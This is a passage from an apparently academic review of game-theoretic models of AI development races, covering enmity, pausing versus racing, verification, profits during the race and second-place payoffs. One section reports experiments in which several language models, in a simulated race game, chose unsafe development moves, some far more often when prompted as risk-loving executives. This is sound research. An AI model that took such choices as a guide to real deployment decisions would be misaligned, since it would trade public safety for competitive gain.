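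Doubling decisiveness therefore does as much damage as doubling enmity, just as doubling κ harmed a level laboratory as much as doubling the payoff gap. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, and that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

Both models take capabilities as given and let each side choose once. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) instead let two states learn about a dangerous technology over time. At each stage, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and disaster −1. These are Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs with 1 subtracted from each.

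In this model, enmity determines whether a close race is more or less dangerous than an uneven one. When enmity is moderate, a state that is behind does not risk deploying an immature version, so the danger rises if it catches up. When enmity is high and the laggard's technology has a reasonable chance of working, the laggard deploys it at once. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In one example, with enmity at 0.3, the laggard holds back once its most powerful version has more than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With enmity at 0.6, the risk has to be higher before it holds back.

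Stafford and colleagues find no case in which more enmity lowers the overall risk. However, making the most powerful version somewhat safer is more likely to raise the total risk when enmity is low, because states with low enmity are the ones that had been avoiding that version and may now start to use it.

### Preference, forecast or mistake

A single number for enmity combines several things. Emery-Xu and colleagues define it as the opportunity cost of losing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the payoff gap W covers hostility, any benefits that spill over to the loser, and how quickly the winner gains a military advantage. Bova and colleagues suggest that a firm may prefer a rival's win to a disaster because being first brings only a modest advantage, or because the disaster would damage the economy the firm depends on.

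A government may dislike coming second even if it expects no harm from the winner, but how much it minds losing also depends in large part on what it expects the winner to do. Stafford and colleagues remark that Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, whereas Russia might. British leaders presumably do not enjoy losing to Americans, but they do not expect an American weapon to be used against them.

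Evidence can change a follower's enmity without changing its values, because enmity also depends on how the follower expects a winning rival to behave. Suppose a follower values a rival's victory at 0.9 if the rival turns out to be benign and at 0.1 if it turns out to be hostile. If the follower thinks both equally likely, its enmity is 0.5. If it raises the chance of a benign winner to 75 per cent, its enmity falls to 0.3. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with a lead of 0.2, this change lets the leader raise its safety from 0.4 to 0.67, even though neither team has become more capable.

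A forecast can also be wrong. If 75 per cent was correct, the follower's excessive suspicion raised the chance of disaster from 33 to 60 per cent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry about a related mistake in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States not to provoke a race that could end badly for everyone. Their concern is a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel threatened and respond in kind. The race would then cause some of the enmity, although in the models enmity is fixed before the race begins.

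Overestimating how close a rival is to success is a different error. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Albert Einstein's later statement that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. He had misjudged the German programme's prospects. He had no reason to think better of a German victory, so his enmity, as these models use the term, could have stayed just as high. But a correct estimate of Germany's progress would have removed most of the reason to hurry.

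Armstrong and colleagues propose to reduce enmity by building trust, sharing technology, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Trust improves what the follower expects from a rival's win, while shared technology gives the loser something of value even if its opinion of the winner doesn't change. If hostility is a fixed preference, sharing is more promising than building trust, but it requires the leader to give away part of what it was racing for.

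### Pausing or racing

Roussel and colleagues replace the sliding scale of safety with two options, pausing and racing, because they think governments decide this way. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, pausing is a safety level of 1 and racing is 0.85. As before, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

Let q be a state's chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and let σ measure how much luck affects the result. With s standing for the safety level of a racing state, a state should pause against a pausing rival if

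C > qW(1 − exp(−(1 − s)/σ))/(1 − s) − 1,

and against a racing rival if

C > qWs(exp((1 − s)/σ) − 1)/(1 − s) − 1.

When s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1, these conditions become C > 5.18qW − 1 and C > 19.7qW − 1. When two states are level, q is one half, and in a winner-take-all race the formulas give the earlier thresholds of about 1.6 and 8.9.

Roussel and colleagues use the two thresholds to divide races into four strategic worlds. When two states are level in a winner-take-all race, a catastrophe cost below 1.6 puts them in Preemption, where each races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where each wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

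Subversion, the remaining world, requires one state to be ahead. Suppose that the frontrunner would win 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice, that the winner takes everything, and that C is 3. The frontrunner pauses even if the laggard races, since it still has a 62 per cent chance of winning and avoids endangering itself. The laggard races because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize instead of nothing, the laggard, whose racing would have created the danger, prefers to pause too.

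The payoffs here are the same as Armstrong and colleagues' when both are measured from catastrophe, though the results look different. A safe win is then worth 1 + C and a safe loss is worth W less, so enmity is W/(1 + C). When the two states are level and σ is 0.1, pausing is the best reply to a pausing rival if enmity is below 0.39, and to a racing rival if it is below 0.10. The corresponding payoff ratios are 0.61 and 0.90. If luck matters more and σ is 0.2, these ratios fall to about 0.43 and 0.68.

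Roussel and colleagues attribute Trust and Subversion partly to letting catastrophe be worse than defeat, but Armstrong and colleagues already allowed for that with any enmity below 1. Restricting states to two options makes a larger difference. Suppose two states are level, with W at 1 and C at 2.3, so that enmity is about 0.30. If its rival pauses, a state loses by dropping to a safety level of 0.85 but gains by dropping to 0.95, so the mutual pause is no longer stable once small cuts are possible. The chance of winning follows the same curve as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, with m equal to 1/σ, so both states end up at a safety level of 2/(mη), or about 0.66. They then face a one-in-three chance of catastrophe, compared with no risk under a mutual pause.

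Two evenly matched states that can choose any safety level take every precaution only when enmity is 0.2 or less, which in a winner-take-all race means a C of at least 4. A pause with clear rules, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, might bring states closer to the case where they have only two options. A vague promise to be careful would still allow small cuts in safety.

### RAND's two countries

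*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by RAND, an American research organisation, presents a simpler model with an explicit second-place payoff. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and one of them is certain to develop AGI. The first mover receives A and the second mover B, which correspond to F and S. If either country accelerates, both also lose c, which represents risks such as misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

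Each country has an even chance of arriving first if both choose the same pace. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. A country that accelerates against a restrained rival therefore raises its own chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, and doing so pays when

(0.5 − x)(F − S) > c.

The left side is the payoff gap multiplied by a change in the odds, as in the cost of a delay. If the condition holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it fails, joint restraint is also an equilibrium, and the countries face a coordination game, in which each wants to match the other.

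Dividing by F shows that the race is a prisoner's dilemma when the payoff ratio is below 1 − c/(F(0.5 − x)). Suppose x is 0.3, so that a restrained country has a 30 per cent chance of beating an accelerating rival. The ratio then has to be below 0.9 if c is 2 per cent of the first-place payoff, below 0.75 if c is 5 per cent, and below 0.5 if c is 10 per cent. If c is 20 per cent or more, even a winner-take-all race is not a prisoner's dilemma.

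If F exceeds S, a country in this model always accelerates when its rival does, however large c is, because one country's acceleration imposes the full cost on both and the other's restraint does not reduce it. Tan similarly assumes that a government faces the same expected ruin whoever deploys first. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the results would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a state that pauses while its rival races may still win and avert the catastrophe, which is why Safe Harmony can exist there.

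In the repeated version, the countries choose a pace in every round, and AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p. The countries also earn returns on ordinary AI along the way. If each country must commit to one pace for the whole race, repetition helps only when a country earns more during the race from joint restraint than from accelerating alone.

Repetition helps much more if countries can react to each other. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", in which both countries keep to the baseline pace until one breaks away, and then both accelerate for good. If the returns earned along the way are the same at either pace, their formula implies that restraint holds when c exceeds (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(F − S). With F at 100, S at zero and x at 0.3, joint restraint in the one-shot game requires c to be more than 20. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round,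 the grim trigger lowers that threshold to 2, because a country that cheats has only a 10 per cent chance of benefiting before its rival responds but is certain to suffer the harm of an accelerated race.

This result is probably too hopeful. In the model, a country's chance of arriving first depends only on the current round, so a year of secret acceleration gives it no lasting lead once the rival notices. In practice, a cheater would keep the systems and knowledge it had gained. The threat also works only if each country can detect a change in the other's pace, which is why Abraham and colleagues put much weight on verification.

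### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

The race between the laboratories may be a coordination game rather than the prisoner's dilemma that Axios and Martin saw. In a prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory would keep racing even if it were certain that its rivals had stopped. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a coordination game if each would slow down once it had the assurance that Martin thought they wanted. Roussel and colleagues credit two earlier papers, one by Katzke and Futerman and one by Young, with making this argument about states. In that argument, a race makes both war and loss of control more likely, so the obstacle to restraint is a lack of trust.

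How much a loser minds the rival's win affects what an agreement must include. Reliable inspection may be enough in a coordination game, because each side wants to comply as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, inspection only reveals cheating, so the agreement also needs penalties or a change in the payoffs.

No model supports one answer for every race. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find that when disaster risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. If firms cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each continuing in the hope that the other will give up first. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. In Root's model, repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, whereas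 Abraham and colleagues find the opposite, but adding existential risks that accumulate could make cooperation possible.

Roussel, Abraham and their colleagues assume that somebody eventually builds the system even if both sides hold back, so a restrained state still has its usual chance of finishing first or second. Under a lasting ban, nobody would receive either payoff. Suppose that both states get zero under the ban, and that a state that breaks it and builds alone has an 85 per cent chance of a safe win, worth 1, and a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, worth −C. Breaking the ban then has a higher expected payoff than keeping it if 0.85 is more than 0.15C, that is, if C is below about 5.7. The second-place payoff does not affect this choice, because a state that builds alone never comes second.

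The second-place payoff still affects whether the states prefer a ban to an open race. If each has an even chance of winning and the winner takes everything, both prefer the ban when C is above 2.8, so they face a prisoner's dilemma when C is between 2.8 and 5.7. If the loser keeps 30 per cent, the lower limit rises to 3.7 because racing is more attractive to both. A larger second-place payoff thus makes it easier for a developer to slow down in a race that will happen anyway, but it does not reduce the temptation to break a ban and may weaken the case for having one.

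## Profits earned during the race

In most of the models discussed so far, the racers receive nothing until the end. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams compete to build a single system, and in Gan's, laboratories compete for a prize that one of them collects after the takeoff period. Real AI developers sell products throughout the race. A company with the second-best system still has customers, and it may have the best system a few months later.

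When companies earn income throughout the race, the first- and second-place payoffs, F and S, are each the sum of profits over time. These profits depend on how far apart the companies are and for how long. A company that falls a week behind therefore loses a little profit, whereas in a race for one prize it could lose the whole prize.

### What a lag costs in a continuing market

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm's rate of profit, exp(αA − βB), rises with its own capability, A, and falls with its rival's, B. Suppose the leader has capability A and the follower trails by G. If the follower drew level, each firm would earn exp((α − β)A). With the gap, the leader earns e^(βG) times that amount and the follower e^(−αG) times. Dividing the second by the first gives the follower's profit as a share of the leader's:

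e^(−(α + β)G).

If both firms keep developing at the same speed, the gap stays at G and this share never changes. Both firms also discount the future equally, and a disaster ends both firms' profits at once. The payoff ratio, S/F, therefore also equals e^(−(α + β)G). With α = 2 and β = 1, the follower earns half as much as the leader when it trails by 0.23, and 22 per cent as much when it trails by 0.5. At top speed a firm gains one unit of capability per unit of time, so these gaps are also time lags.

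Suppose two firms are level in the race and one stops for a tenth of a unit of time. From then on it earns 18 per cent less than if it had kept going, because its capability is always 0.1 lower and e^(−0.2) is 0.82. Its rival earns 11 per cent more. If both firms stop, each earns 9.5 per cent less. In this example, a coordinated pause of the kind Amodei proposed would cost each firm about half as much as pausing alone.

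The 18 per cent loss is the same whether a firm is far ahead, level or far behind, because β multiplies only the rival's capability. In the contest for a prize, however, a month of delay reduced a laboratory's chance of winning by the largest amount when the race was close.

### When firms hold back without being forced to

Both firms in this model are in danger once the leader passes the safety threshold, the level that safety research has reached. The threshold rises at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. The hazard grows with the leader's distance above the threshold, so a pause doesn't end the danger immediately.

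Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans, racing and pacing. Under racing, both firms always develop at top speed. Under pacing, a firm that is behind hurries to catch up, and a leader close enough to the safety threshold waits for its rival. Once the firms are level, they advance only as fast as safety research does.

Whether each plan is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard at which racing permanently from the safety threshold would be worth as much to the firms as it is under the actual hazard. The table gives the boundaries in general and for α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2.

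| Effective hazard | In the example | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between the two boundaries | 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The lower boundary is how much faster each firm's profits grow when both race than when both pace. If the hazard is below it, both firms prefer the race despite its risks, and neither has a reason to hold back. The upper boundary is how much faster a firm's profits grow if it races rather than paces against a rival that always races. If the hazard is above it, a leader does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never slows. The earlier example has an effective hazard of 0.9, which falls between the boundaries. In that example, both firms preferred joint restraint but neither could bring it about alone.

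These risks of disaster are high. If the unit of time is a year, a racing firm's profits in the example grow 2.7-fold every year. Pacing is an equilibrium only if a constant hazard would give at least a 39 per cent chance of disaster per year, and racing remains one until that chance exceeds 63 per cent. Both figures would be lower if profits grew more slowly. They would also be lower if firms cared about people outside the firm, because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model count only their own lost profits.

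Whether firms race harder when the follower earns less depends on why it earns less. If the hazard is constant once a firm passes the safety threshold, a follower that trails by 0.1 earns 74 per cent of the leader's profit in the example. Raising either β from 1 to 1.5 or α from 2 to 2.5 lowers this to 70 per cent. But the higher β moves the boundaries from 0.5 and 1 to 0.25 and 1, so pacing becomes possible at lower risk, while the higher α moves them to 0.75 and 1.25, so racing continues at higher risk.

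A higher β helps sustain restraint because each firm sees at once when the other speeds up. If one firm abandons the common pace, its rival immediately starts racing too, so the first firm gains no lead. The resulting race between equals is worth less when each firm's progress does more damage to the other. Since instant detection means neither firm spends any time in second place, the follower's profit has little influence on whether restraint holds.

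Fudenberg and Koh show that this doesn't depend on their particular profit formula. Suppose the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary and both firms threaten to race forever after any breach. Then permanent pacing can hold if and only if each firm prefers it to joint racing at every stage. The condition compares two situations in which the firms are level.

The follower's position matters again when detection is slow. Suppose each firm sees its rival's progress only after a lag L, when the rival releases a model it has been developing in private. A firm that starts racing in secret then builds a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and keeps it. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formulas imply that firms can sustain pacing with a lag of up to about 0.6. By then, a firm that cheats could be far enough ahead that its rival earns only 40 per cent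 as much. With a hazard of 0.6, the longest tolerable lag is about 0.09. If the unit is a year, these lags are about seven months and one month.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress. They suggest that an outside evaluator working inside each company, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the lag. Amodei's plan begins with evaluators of this kind.

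Pacing also has to begin early. A leader already far above the safety threshold keeps racing even under the pacing plan, because it would lose too much growth waiting for safety research to catch up, and the danger would continue in the meantime.

### A stream of income with a prize at the end

An older family of models includes both a finish line and income earned before reaching it. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts proposed in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* (2019) that models should let teams earn money from intermediate AI products. Han, Pereira and colleagues developed this idea into a full game in *To regulate or not* (2019).

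Two developers race to reach supremacy in some field of AI, which takes W rounds of safe work. In each round, a developer either follows safety precautions at a cost c or ignores them and works s times as fast. The developers split a market worth b per round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish also collects a prize B, which they split if they tie. A developer that never takes precautions has a probability p_r of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. In the main version, a careful rival keeps its own earnings after such a disaster.

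Han and colleagues set b at 4, c at 1, s at 1.5 and B at 10,000. A careful developer racing against a careless one then earns 0.6 per round. If the careless developer escapes disaster, it earns 2.4 per round plus the prize. When the race takes 100 rounds of safe work, the prize adds 150 per round to the winner's income, and the loser makes 0.4 per cent as much as the winner. When it takes a million rounds, the prize adds only 0.015 per round, and the loser makes 25 per cent as much. Market earnings per round are the same in both races, but the longer one gives the loser more time to earn and spreads the prize over more rounds.

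Players in the population tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more, rather than calculate an equilibrium. Safety usually spreads if it earns more than carelessness against a rival equally likely to be careful or careless. The next table uses the game's payoffs to show how likely disaster must be for that to happen, assuming that s is 1.5 and nobody detects carelessness.

| Market per round, b, compared with prize per round, B/W | Disaster probability needed if safety costs nothing | If safety costs a quarter of b |
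|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 78% | 78% |
| Equal | 58% | 73% |
| Ten times as large | 28% | 66% |
| Prize negligible | 18% | 64% |

A larger market relative to the prize always weakens the temptation to skip safety, because a careful developer that falls behind still gets 40 per cent of each round's market. The size of the effect depends on what safety costs. Precautions cost very little relative to a huge prize in a short race, where only speed matters, but in a long race they reduce the income that developers are competing for. With the values Han and colleagues chose, safety costs a quarter of b, so moving from a prize to a stream of income lowers the required probability by only 14 percentage points.

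Income during the race also gives customers some power. In Han and colleagues' model, others may discover a developer's carelessness in any round, and the developer then earns nothing from that round's market. A 10 per cent chance of discovery lowers the last figure in the table from 64 to 56 per cent. In the 100-round race, the same chance makes almost no difference, because a developer that loses a round's sales can still win the prize. This explains why, in their simulations with a 60 per cent probability of disaster, careless developers took over the population when the race was short and careful ones did when it was long.

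Discovery can also make developers more careful than is good for them. In a very long race with a 50 per cent chance of discovery, safety is more profitable however unlikely a disaster is, although two developers would earn more by both being careless if the probability of disaster were below a third. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators might need to encourage risk-taking in that case. Their conclusion is based only on the developers' earnings, and a regulator would also have to consider how carelessness affects everyone else.

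The simulations assume that every developer is equally likely to compete with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places developers on networks where most have only a few rivals and a small number have many. Carelessness became much rarer on these networks, in both short and long races. The results barely changed on a regular grid, where all developers have the same number of rivals.

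### People in a race

People may not behave as these models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid volunteers to play a version of the game online. They recruited 471 people and analysed data from 338 of them, who had played in 172 pairs.

Each player took the role of a company and chose Safe or Unsafe in every round. Safe moved the company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point that round, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

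A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. A loser never faced this risk, however often it had chosen Unsafe. It kept its points from the rounds but received none of the prize.

Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent and 56.4 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand with a choice among lotteries, did not predict what they did in the race. In the group with a 10 per cent maximum risk, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64.0 per cent of the time.

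People played much the same way when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60 per cent, even though second place had become the better position. Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, while the other starts with Safe and then copies its opponent. The copier stays half a step behind and loses, but it earns 16.6 points over nine rounds with no risk of a setback. The winner earns 118.4 points if it avoids a setback. Its expected earnings are 107 points when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, 47 when it is 60 per cent and 12 when it is 90 per cent. A player in the 90 per cent group who understood this would have been content to lose.

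The researchers found the effect in the paper's title by searching the data after their predictions had failed. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 34 per cent higher for each step they trailed. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, trailing by one step corresponds to choosing it 57 per cent of the time. The result was only just statistically significant by the usual standard, and it was not significant when the researchers left each player's first-round choice out of the analysis.

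The pattern also held in only part of the game. After rounds in which both players had chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that the player in front was more likely than the one behind to choose Unsafe again. When the researchers fitted a single effect of position to all rounds, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, though the difference could have been due to chance. These data therefore don't support the general claim that falling behind drives unsafe development.

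The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 80 per cent higher if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. People seem to have reacted more to a rival's unsafe choice than to the gap between them. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that even this is an association, since each choice depends on everything that both players did before.

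### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same two-player game and compared 420 sequences of the models' play with 340 of people's. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. The rate was 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and 54 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

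Most models also used only a few patterns of play. A computer program that grouped similar sequences found eleven common patterns, all of which appeared in the human players' choices. Claude Opus 5 used only two. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent, so it responded to risk far more sharply than people did.

Pham and colleagues studied trailing players by running games with three to five copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano's choices fit the idea that trailing players take more risks. It chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 per cent when it was last. Position hardly mattered for GPT-5.4-nano, which chose Unsafe 84 per cent of the time when it was leading or tied and 87 per cent when it was last.

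Instructions mattered far more. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time when it was in the lead and 50 per cent when it was in last place. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal arises because Unsafe moves are faster, so a copy of the model that has often chosen Unsafe is more likely to be in front, even if being in front has no effect on its next choice. The same problem affects any comparison of leaders and followers in the human data.

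The models' understanding of the game is also uncertain. Pham and colleagues tested an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. That model is small, so its errors may be a poor guide to the other seven. But those seven did not take the same test, so a high or low rate of Unsafe choices could reflect bad arithmetic as easily as a view about risk.

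### An untested second prize

Neither experiment varied the second-place payoff. The winner always received 100 points and the loser nothing, and the round payoffs never changed. The risk treatments changed the danger of winning, and therefore how much a careless winner could expect to keep. The experiments therefore can't show whether people or models would take fewer risks if they lost less by finishing second.

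Judging by the game's payoffs, such a test might find that a second prize makes players more careful. Suppose each player must choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round, and the maximum risk is 60 per cent. Under the original rules, a player facing an Unsafe rival expects 27 points from Unsafe and 5 from Safe, so both players choosing Unsafe is an equilibrium. If the loser instead received 50 points and tied players split the two prizes, getting 75 each, that player would expect 37 points from Unsafe and 55 from Safe. Both choosing Unsafe would then no longer be an equilibrium, while both choosing Safe would remain one.

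Part of that improvement depends on the loser avoiding the setback. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster caused by the leader also ends the follower's profits, so a careful follower would not be protected. Players who can change their choice each round would also still be tempted to cheat. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move is enough to win by half a step and take the larger prize, with a setback risk of about 7 per cent in a nine-round game.

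## When arriving second pays better than arriving first

In Roussel and colleagues' model, the second-place payoff, S, can equal the first-place payoff, F, but not exceed it. Economists who study ordinary products often let S exceed F, because a company that copies a proven product can make more money than the company that invented it. A delay is then profitable even if the laboratory does no safety work in the meantime. If F is 100 and S is 120, a delay that lowers a laboratory's chance of arriving first by ten percentage points raises its expected payoff by 2.

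### Preemption and attrition

Suppose two firms are ready to release the same product, and each must choose to release it now or wait. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If both wait, each also loses d because sales start later. The table shows a firm's average payoff.

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases now | (F + S)/2 | F |
| Firm waits | S | (F + S)/2 − d |

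Releasing now instead of waiting gains the firm (F − S)/2 if its rival releases and (F − S)/2 + d if its rival waits. When F is larger than S, both amounts are positive, so each firm releases at once whatever it expects the other to do, which economists call preemption.

When S is larger than F, a firm that expects its rival to release should wait. If it expects its rival to wait, it should release only if d is more than half the difference between S and F. With F at 60, S at 100 and d at 30, each firm does best by doing the opposite of its rival. In the equilibrium where both firms follow the same strategy, each releases with probability one third, so both wait four times out of nine. Repeating the choice turns it into a war of attrition. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (Stańczak and Struski, 2026) defines this as a contest where waiting is costly but the player who outwaits the other wins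 the prize.

### Why a follower can earn more

A follower can learn from the pioneer's mistakes. Suppose a product costs 30 to launch and nobody knows whether it will work. If it does, the pioneer earns 100 and a follower 80. A follower launches only after seeing the pioneer succeed, so it never wastes the 30. If the chance of success is 90 per cent, going first is worth 60 on average and going second 45. If the chance is 50 per cent, going first is worth 20 and going second 25. Firms in this example prefer second place when the chance of success is below 60 per cent. Stańczak and Struski credit the economist Heidrun Hoppe with showing in 2000 that this kind of uncertainty can turn a preemption game into a waiting game. The follower has this advantage only if it survives the pioneer's failure. It would not survive in Tan's model, where a failed deployment ruins both sides.

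Cheap imitation and uncertain demand also favour the follower. *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) combines the two. Two identical firms watch a market whose size grows and fluctuates, and each chooses how large the market must be before it enters. The first to enter pays I and has the market to itself until the second pays K to enter. Each then earns a duopoly profit, which is less than half of a monopolist's profit.

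Let x be the monopoly profit divided by the duopoly profit. Let β be a measure of discounting that is always above 1 and falls when demand grows faster or fluctuates more. The firms compete to enter first if K/I is above a critical value, and to enter second if it is below. That value is

((1 + β(x − 1))/x^β)^(1/(β − 1)).

Suppose the interest rate is 10 per cent and x is 2.25, its value when demand falls linearly with price. In a market with no growth and an annual volatility of 10 per cent, β is 5, and firms prefer to go second only if imitation costs less than 60 per cent of what the original cost. With growth of 5 per cent and volatility of 30 per cent, this critical value rises to 73 per cent, because a firm gains more by waiting to see how the market develops. If competition is fiercer, so that a monopolist earns four times as much as a duopolist, the critical value in the first market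 falls to 35 per cent.

In this model, the follower therefore has an advantage only if imitation saves it enough money to make up for the monopoly profits that the pioneer earns before the follower arrives. For AI models, this depends on how much a follower can learn from a rival's released system and how quickly.

When imitation is cheap enough, neither firm enters until the market is at least x times the size at which a firm that would never face a rival would enter. The firms' combined expected profit is highest at the critical imitation cost, where neither has a reason to rush to be first or wait to be second. A pioneer can raise the cost of imitation by patenting more aggressively or making its product harder to reverse-engineer, so it partly controls the payoff to second place.

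Firms may begin to hold back on research well before S reaches F. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) models two firms whose costly research effort determines their chance of making a discovery at any moment. Let V be the value to a firm of being in a race that nobody has won yet. If S is above V, a firm would rather see its rival win today than have the race continue. Each firm then benefits from the other's research and does too little of its own.

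In Doraszelski's example, the discovery takes three years on average when the loser gets nothing, and each firm works about twice as hard as it would if the two decided together. When the loser receives as much as the winner, the discovery takes nearly seven years, and each firm works little more than half as hard as it would under a joint decision. According to the formulas, the firms go from working too much to working too little when the loser's payoff reaches about 0.52 of the winner's. The release game above has no such effect because releasing a finished product costs nothing there.

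### When a follower gives up

A firm that has fallen behind may also leave the race. In the 1983 patent race described earlier, where losers get nothing, a follower that can't overtake drops out even if it has a good chance of winning by luck. Fudenberg and colleagues show how secrecy can keep the follower in the race.

In the version with secrecy, a discovery requires a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can do nothing, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost, and it sees its rival's progress only up to the end of the previous period. A firm that is two or more steps behind quits, and the leader then slows to one step per period. A firm that is one step behind sometimes quits and sometimes takes two steps, hoping to catch up unnoticed, so the leader must sometimes take two steps as well. Letting firms see each other's progress twice as often halves the largest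 gap at which a follower will still compete.

A larger prize prolongs the contest between firms that are level. If two steps cost 10, both firms go at full speed over the last 10 steps when the patent is worth 110, and over the last 20 when it is worth 210.

Winner-take-all competition can thus slow a race down by driving the follower out. A larger second-place payoff, S, might keep the follower in if firms must stay in the race to collect it. The leader would then remain under pressure, but each firm would gain less from winning. Fudenberg and colleagues do not calculate which effect is stronger.

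### Stopping second in *Racing to Ruin*

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh find a war of attrition over which firm stops developing a dangerous technology first. The danger to both firms disappears once both have stopped for good, but each learns only after a random delay that the other has stopped.

During that delay, the technology of the firm that stopped first stands still while its rival's improves, and the rival may still cause a disaster. The firm that stops second ends up with the better product. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the interest rate is 0.1, the hazard is 1, and a firm's profit grows at a rate of 0.5 from its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 0.25 from its rival's. The table applies their formulas to this example, assuming that time is measured in years, and shows what each position is worth at the moment the first firm stops, in multiples of current annual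 profit.

| Average delay before a stop is seen | Stopping first | Stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 6 months | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 2 years | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| 15 years | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Each firm gets 10 if both stop at the same moment and about 1.2 if neither ever stops, in which case disaster is eventually certain. A firm therefore prefers a simultaneous stop, but it would rather stop second than first. When the average delay is more than 15 years, stopping first is worth less than racing on, so racing forever becomes an equilibrium. When detection is fast, the formulas imply that firms unable to settle on a common stopping date each keep racing for about as long as the average delay.

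In Billette de Villemeur and colleagues' model, a firm waits because it would profit from being the follower, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* a firm holds out because it would profit from being ahead when the race ends. In *Racing to Ruin*, the firm that stops second is the technological leader, so the war of attrition arises even though first place pays better than second. Raising the follower's profit would weaken the reason to hold out, because a firm that stopped first would lose less by being slightly behind.

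Faster detection does not always help if the firms distrust each other. Fudenberg and Koh also consider rivals that might be irrational and never stop. Suppose each firm in the same example thinks the other has only about an 8 per cent chance of being rational. With an average detection delay of three years, rational firms can still agree to stop together. With a delay of one year, they can't, because each would rather keep going until it saw that the other had stopped, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. Once the delay falls below about seven months, a firm is willing to stop first, since a rational rival would soon follow.

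These results depend on stops being permanent. Fudenberg and Koh note that if firms could resume development, the threat of doing so could support either an earlier stop or a longer race. The hazard in the example is also extreme, with a 63 per cent chance of disaster in each year of development.

### Whether a high second-place payoff makes a race safer

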